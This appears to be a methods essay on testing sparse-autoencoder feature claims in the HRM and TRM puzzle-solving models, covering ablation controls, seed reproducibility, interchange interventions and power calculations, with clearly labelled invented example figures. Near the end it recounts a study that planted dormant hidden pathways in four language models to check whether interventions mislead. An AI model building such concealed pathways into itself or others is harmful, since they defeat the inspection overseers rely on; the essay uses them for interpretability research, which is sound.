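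Indirect evidence from TRM also suggests that the activations themselves differ between parts of the computation. *LASER*, by Çakar, Raghu and Zheng, found that they lie mostly along a small number of directions, but that this number varies sharply from one part to another. An SAE's features mainly capture whatever varies most in the activations it was trained on. At another cycle, the SAE may reconstruct the state poorly, so an ablation there would do more damage through reconstruction error and be weaker evidence about the feature.

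Efstathiou and Balwani used SAEs to track TRM's features over time on Sudoku-Extreme. They found that the model forms a hypothesis early, after which feature activity becomes almost periodic and mainly stabilizes the solution instead of refining it. TRM's schedule could produce this periodicity, because every pass repeats the same sequence of low-level and high-level updates. A feature that responds to one point in that sequence would switch on and off at regular intervals even if the answer never changed.

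A feature can be active in most passes without helping to find the answer. Suppose a corridor feature stays on from step 2 to step 15 of a maze run, but HRM already had a valid route by step 1. The feature may keep that route in place, or it may just reflect a route that other parts of the state maintain. Its activity in those steps can't show that it helped choose the corridor. Even if removing it at step 10 doesn't change the answer, it may still have helped choose the corridor, because the network may have used it at step 0 or 1, or rebuilt it by step 11.

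## How should a claim about a corridor or constraint-group feature be tested?

"This feature represents this corridor" is too vague to test, because no particular result follows from it. A testable version names the feature, the segment, the step, the intervention, the expected change and a result that would refute it. An invented example for HRM could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
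|---|---|
| Feature | Feature 300 in an SAE trained on z_L |
| Segment | In each maze, the longest corridor that crosses the upper-left 10×10 block |
| Step | Steps 0 and 1 |
| Intervention | Removing the feature from every cell |
| Expected change | More invalid paths in mazes where HRM normally routes through that corridor |
| Refuting result | No more extra failures there than comparable features cause, in a test large enough to detect a difference of 8 points |

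The rule for the segment picks out a corridor in each maze on the assumption that the feature stands for a region of the grid. If the feature instead stands for a role, such as "a dead end near the goal", its effect should follow the same corridor when the researcher rotates the maze by a quarter turn. The effect of a region feature should move to whichever corridor now crosses the upper-left block.

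The example uses z_L because Miyanishi and Morimura found more local features in z_L than in z_H for HRM on mazes, and because donor z_L states damaged HRM's routes more than donor z_H states did. It uses the first two steps because HRM usually has a valid path by step 1.

### Fixing the segments first

The researcher should write down the rule for drawing corridors before looking at any effects. One option is to end a corridor at every open cell with three or more open neighbours. The researcher should also choose the feature on one half of the mazes and test it on the other half.

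On the test mazes, researchers can compare the share of the effect inside the corridor with the share inside random connected regions that have the same number of open cells. If those regions can start anywhere, any feature with a compact effect will pass this test. A stricter test starts each region at the cell with the largest effect, so the regions differ from the corridor mainly in being drawn without regard to where it ends.

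Even the stricter test may favour corridors slightly. When Miyanishi and Morimura examined the Jacobian for one TRM maze, some corridor stretches had local influence, while some cells at bottlenecks or near junctions had wider influence. Whichever feature a researcher removes, less of the effect may therefore stay inside a region that crosses a junction than inside a corridor. Running the same comparison on control features would show how large this advantage is.

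Sudoku allows a version of this test. A 3×3 window fits on the grid in 49 positions, and only nine of them are boxes. Sliding the window one column away from a box leaves six of its nine cells inside the box. If the effect is spread evenly over the box and stops at its border, the window's share of the effect falls by a third. But if the effect is just compact, the shifted window should often capture as much of it as the box does.

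### Other seeds and random dictionaries

A second SAE, trained from a different seed, should contain a feature with the same effect. Features usually reappear in this way when the dictionary is small. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two runs matched on 91.8% of features with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), runs with 15 features matched on 93.3%. The puzzle dictionaries have 2,048 features, so failing to find a corridor feature again would weaken the claim about it, although these results come from other kinds of network.

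Two features can point in similar directions but have different effects when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares the effects of removing each feature, using SAEs trained on image data. A pair passes if the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. Suppose removing a corridor feature lowers the "path" logit by 2 at each of 12 cells, and removing its match lowers it by 1.2 at the same cells. The difference is 0.8 per cell, or 40% of the first effect, so the pair passes. If removing the match lowered the logit by only 0.8, the difference would be 60% and the pair would fail.

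If no single feature matches, the same method builds a replacement from up to eight features in the second dictionary. This may often be necessary, because Li found that a single feature direction from another seed was enough to fit only about 20% of directions, even in SAEs trained on the same model.

Li also tested whether attribution graphs carry over between seeds. These graphs record how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Combinations of features from a second seed reproduced 57% of the whole graph, measured by squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matches. For the part of the graph that involved the first seed's active features, combinations reproduced 85%, but this share fell to 47% when Li kept only the features active in the second seed. Most of the loss came from features just below the activation cutoff.

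These were TopK SAEs. A ReLU SAE doesn't have TopK's hard cutoff, so its graphs may be more stable. Still, a claim that a corridor feature drives a junction feature should come with a graph from a second seed that includes the inactive features.

Checking whether a feature reappears across seeds is especially important if the researcher selects features by how much damage their removal does, as Miyanishi and Morimura did. In the language models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 1% of the features in use almost never reappeared in another run, yet they accounted for 2 to 66 times as much of the total ablation importance as their number would predict. In the worst cases, they ranked highest. A search for high-impact features could therefore select the least reproducible ones.

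The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Checking stability can also expose some features that look meaningful only because they are easy to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the features scored high for readability but didn't reappear across seeds.

The researcher should then repeat the whole search with a frozen random dictionary, including the choice of the best feature. Korznikov and colleagues drew random directions either uniformly or so that they varied in the same way as real activations. The second kind is probably harder to beat, because its directions are concentrated in the parts of the space that the network uses most. If the best random feature does as well on the test mazes as feature 300, the result is not evidence that SAE training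 found anything special.

### Removing the feature and nothing else

Four runs can separate the harm from removing the feature from the harm done by the SAE's imperfect copy. Write h for the original activation, ĥ for the copy, c for the feature's coefficient and d for its direction:

```
untouched             h
copy only             ĥ
copy without feature  ĥ − c·d
corrected removal     ĥ − c·d + (h − ĥ)  =  h − c·d
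```

The effect of the feature is the difference between the second and third runs, or between the first and fourth. In the corrected version, the copy cancels, so the researcher only has to subtract c·d from the original activation.

In HRM, the researcher should recalculate the reconstruction error each time they remove the feature, because removing it changes the states that follow. A test by Li, which kept the old error, shows the risk of not doing so. Li predicted how an edit would change a later layer's features and put those predictions into the model. The method that predicted the features best gave estimates of the model's output that were worse than assuming no change.

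The correction could hide an effect of removing the feature, because the reconstruction error may contain a second copy of the corridor information that HRM could still use. A null result from the corrected run is therefore stronger if the uncorrected run also shows no effect.

### Choosing the controls

The control features should be active about as often and as strongly as feature 300, and removing them should change the state by about the same amount. They should also be active in compact groups of cells. Otherwise, the test might show only that concentrated damage breaks more routes than scattered damage.

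Another useful control subtracts the same feature direction, with the same coefficients, at a different corridor of the same length. If this damages routes through the first corridor equally, the place where the feature is active doesn't matter much.

With N controls, the lowest possible p-value for "this feature does more selective damage than its controls" is 1/(N + 1), so 19 controls are just enough for a result at the 5% level. If the researcher tries 30 candidate features on the test mazes and corrects for this by dividing the threshold by 30, they need 599 controls. Rodrigues and Kang's dictionary has only 249 reasonably active features, and fewer still would be good matches. It is more practical to choose one feature using the first half of the mazes.

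The same applies to other choices. Thirty features, two states, four steps and three strengths make 720 possible tests, of which about 36 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a statistical method for causal claims that remains valid when researchers adapt the experiment as results come in, which would help if they want to stop as soon as the answer is clear.

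### Swapping a feature between mazes

Ablation can show that HRM needs a feature for some routes, but the feature might represent several different things about them. An interchange intervention tests more directly what the feature represents. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be running, then takes the feature's value from the run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. They then check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

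*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. The two rarely give the same answer after every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps where they do, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an explanation is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes partial agreement as the realistic goal for large networks.

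For feature 300, the proposed algorithm could first check whether the corridor is open and then find the shortest route. The researcher makes pairs of mazes that differ in one cell, which is open in the first and a wall in the second. They run HRM on the first maze but insert the feature's coefficients from the second. If the feature represents whether the corridor is open, HRM should go around the corridor even though it is open in the input.

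The reverse swap should send the route through the wall, much as Spies and colleagues did with single connections. Routes in Maze-Hard are longer than 110 steps, so HRM is very unlikely to produce the predicted route by chance. Even a modest success rate would therefore be impressive, as long as the rate for control features is near zero.

HRM may overwrite the inserted value, so the researcher should make the swap once in some runs and at every step in others, recording the logits right after each swap and the final route. If a single swap changes the logits but the change then fades, the feature may matter early, and later passes may undo the swap's effect.

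The edit could also be tested at different strengths, by setting the coefficient to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 times its normal value. The effect should grow as the coefficient moves further from normal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats removal this way, as one point on a scale of doses. If nothing happens until the coefficient is far above anything in ordinary runs, the edit may be breaking the network rather than changing the information it uses. A sensible upper limit is the highest value seen in ordinary runs, which Spies and colleagues used.

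A high success rate doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough method of matching networks to algorithms can match any network to any algorithm (recounted in Liu and Chen, 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*). Testing an SAE feature allows less flexibility because the feature's direction is fixed before the test begins. Causal scrubbing, which Asiaee also describes, is a complementary check. The researcher replaces activity with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis is right, HRM's behaviour should stay the same.

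### Comparing the feature with the whole state

It also helps to measure how much effect is available to transfer by swapping the entire z_L vectors at the corridor's cells, which inserts everything the network stores there. A feature that produces half of that effect seems important, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why twice the effect would not make a feature more important.

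For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If swapping the whole vector changes a logit by 2 and swapping only one direction changes it by 4, swapping the rest must change it by −2. The single direction has the larger effect only because that swap leaves out the part of the vector that normally offsets it.

This happens often with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part of a state to swap. On CausalGym, a benchmark for language models, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a swap of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training goal, from maximizing the effect to matching the effect the network itself produces.

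A researcher who picks the feature with the largest effect out of 2,048, or turns up a feature's strength until the route changes, is selecting for a large effect, even though the SAE wasn't trained to produce one.

### Looking for backups

If removing feature 300 has no effect, HRM may have a backup for it. Checking every pair among 249 active features would take about 31,000 tests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, in its review of earlier work, mentions a method that takes fewer tests. It keeps the first set of components removed and looks for others whose removal now does more harm than before. For one feature, that takes 248 further tests.

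Suppose removing feature 300 lowers the share of valid paths by 2 points, removing feature 41 lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 12. If the two effects were independent, removing both would lower it by only 3 points, so the extra 9 suggest that each feature can partly replace the other. The researcher should test the pair again on fresh mazes and compare it with matched pairs, since a search through 248 partners will produce some large effects by chance.

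Removing two features can also do less harm than removing one. If one feature adds 5 along some direction and another subtracts 5, their contributions normally sum to zero. Removing only one leaves 5 or −5, which may never occur in an ordinary run, while removing both restores the zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that breaking such cancellations causes much of the damage from removing its least reproducible features. The same may be true of a corridor feature if removing it alone has a large effect but removing it together with another feature has almost none.

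### A worked corridor example

Suppose the researcher has chosen one feature and tests it only on mazes where the untouched HRM finds a valid path. They remove the feature and, in separate runs, matched random features. The invented results are the percentages of mazes where the path becomes invalid:

| | Normal route uses the corridor | Normal route avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 300 removed | 12 | 3 |
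| Matched random features removed | 4 | 3 |

Removing feature 300 costs 9 points more when the route uses the corridor. But removing random features also costs 1 point more there, perhaps because these mazes are slightly harder. The selectivity is the difference between those differences:

```
(12 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 8 points
```

The number of mazes needed depends on how much these percentages would vary by chance. Suppose each group has n mazes, with one control run per maze, and failures under the two removals are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting 8 points at the 5% level:

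```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12×0.88 + 0.04×0.96 + 2×0.03×0.97) / 0.08²
  ≈ 248
```

That makes about 500 mazes in total. Averaging 20 sets of random features for each maze would lower the number to about 170 per group. It could be lower still, because the same fragile mazes probably fail under both removals. In Rodrigues and Kang's maze test, the gap between top and random features is about one maze out of 300.

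Maze-Hard may be too small for this test. HRM finds valid paths in about 92% of the 1,000 test mazes, so about 460 remain after the researcher sets half aside. If only a tenth of those routes use the chosen corridor, the chance of detecting an 8-point effect falls below 30%. Generating new mazes would help. The researcher could also move the start and goal within a maze to make one version whose route uses the corridor and another whose route avoids it, while keeping both routes as long as those in training.

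Counting valid paths also misses cases where HRM stops following the corridor but finds another valid route, because the removal then appears to have no effect. The researcher should therefore also record how often the route leaves the corridor and still reaches the goal. Removing random features may also cause some switching between equally short routes, so the rate under random removal should be subtracted here too.

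The table below lists possible results and the conclusions they justify. Each pair of numbers gives the failures when the route uses the corridor, then when it avoids it.

| Feature | Controls | Further result | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 | 12 / 3 | None | Routes through this corridor are fragile |
| 12 / 11 | 4 / 3 | None | The feature matters, but not specifically for the corridor |
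| 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 | A frozen random dictionary does as well | HRM is sensitive to some directions here, but there is no evidence that the SAE found a special one |
| 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 | No match in other seeds | The direction matters, but its status as a separate feature may depend on the training run |
| 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 | Swaps don't change the route as predicted | The damage is selective, but the label is unsupported |
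| 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 | Swaps change the route as predicted, and other seeds agree | HRM probably uses this information about the corridor |
| 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | Removing a second feature too gives 12 / 3, and matched pairs don't | HRM probably has a backup |
| 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | No effect in groups, at other steps or immediately after removal | HRM probably doesn't rely on the feature for these routes |

### A Sudoku box

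In a completed Sudoku grid, removing a feature cannot break just one box and leave the rows intact, because a digit that appears twice in one box must be missing from another box in the same rows. When a test damages a pair of boxes, the cause could therefore be the loss of the constraint on just one of them.

Looking at each digit's logit separately avoids this problem. Suppose a box contains a 7 as a clue. In some of the box's empty cells, only this clue rules out a 7, because no clue in the cell's row or column is a 7. If a feature carries the box constraint, removing it should raise the logit for 7 in those cells. The logits for digits that only a row or column rules out should change much less.

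Suppose removing the box feature raises the logits of digits ruled out only by the box by 1.5, and raises the logits of digits ruled out only by a row or column by 0.4. Removing matched features instead raises them by 0.5 and 0.4. The box feature's selectivity is (1.5 − 0.4) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.0 logits. The same design works for a row or column feature if the researcher switches the constraints.

Sudoku also makes it easy to separate a box's position from its contents. Exchanging the top three rows with the middle three gives another valid puzzle, and HRM saw many shuffled puzzles in training. A feature for the top-left box should still act on that position after the exchange, even though the box's contents have changed. The researcher could also make a second puzzle by moving the 7 to a different box in the same rows, then transfer the feature's value between the two puzzles. The logit for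 7 should then move toward its value in the puzzle that supplied the feature's value.

### How interventions can mislead

Swapping part of a state can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose all natural states are points within distance 1 of the origin. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both qualify, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in simple settings like this, swapping coordinates is bound to produce such unnatural states if researchers try enough combinations.

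An unnatural state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when a direction mixes two components: one that correlates with the hypothesised variable but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

Suppose a state has two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 if the corridor is blocked and 0 if it is open, but it does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is 0 in every normal maze. Transferring the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a blocked maze, (1, 0), to an open one, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is now 0.5, although b was 0 in both mazes.

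Swapping the whole state would reveal the problem, because the swap gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Ablation would not reveal it, because removing the same direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which also changes b.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in real networks. Wu and colleagues contested the dormant-pathway interpretation of one of the original examples. To study the problem in cases where the answer was known, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them.

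Measuring how far edited states were from normal states didn't identify the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, a standard distance measure did worse than chance in every model. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen had more success by checking later units in the network. They reran each intervention while keeping those units within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

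In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only for a version of DAS barred from using the genuine direction. An ordinary SAE feature is probably less risky than that restricted version. The same check could be run on HRM, with separate ranges for each step because its states change during a run.

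Self-repair causes the opposite error by hiding the effect of removing something the network does use. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer of a language model made another layer contribute more. The total effect of an ablation therefore doesn't show how much the intact network relied on the ablated part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair occurs across a wide range of text but is imperfect and noisy.

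Part of this compensation comes from normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. HRM also normalises its activations, so removing a large feature could amplify everything else. For example, a vector of length 10 could consist of a feature of length 6 and a perpendicular remainder of length 8. If the feature is removed, rescaling to length 10 makes the remainder 25% larger. The rescaling could hide the loss of the feature, or cause damage unrelated to what the feature represents. Controls matched on size account for some of this, because removing them triggers about the same rescaling.
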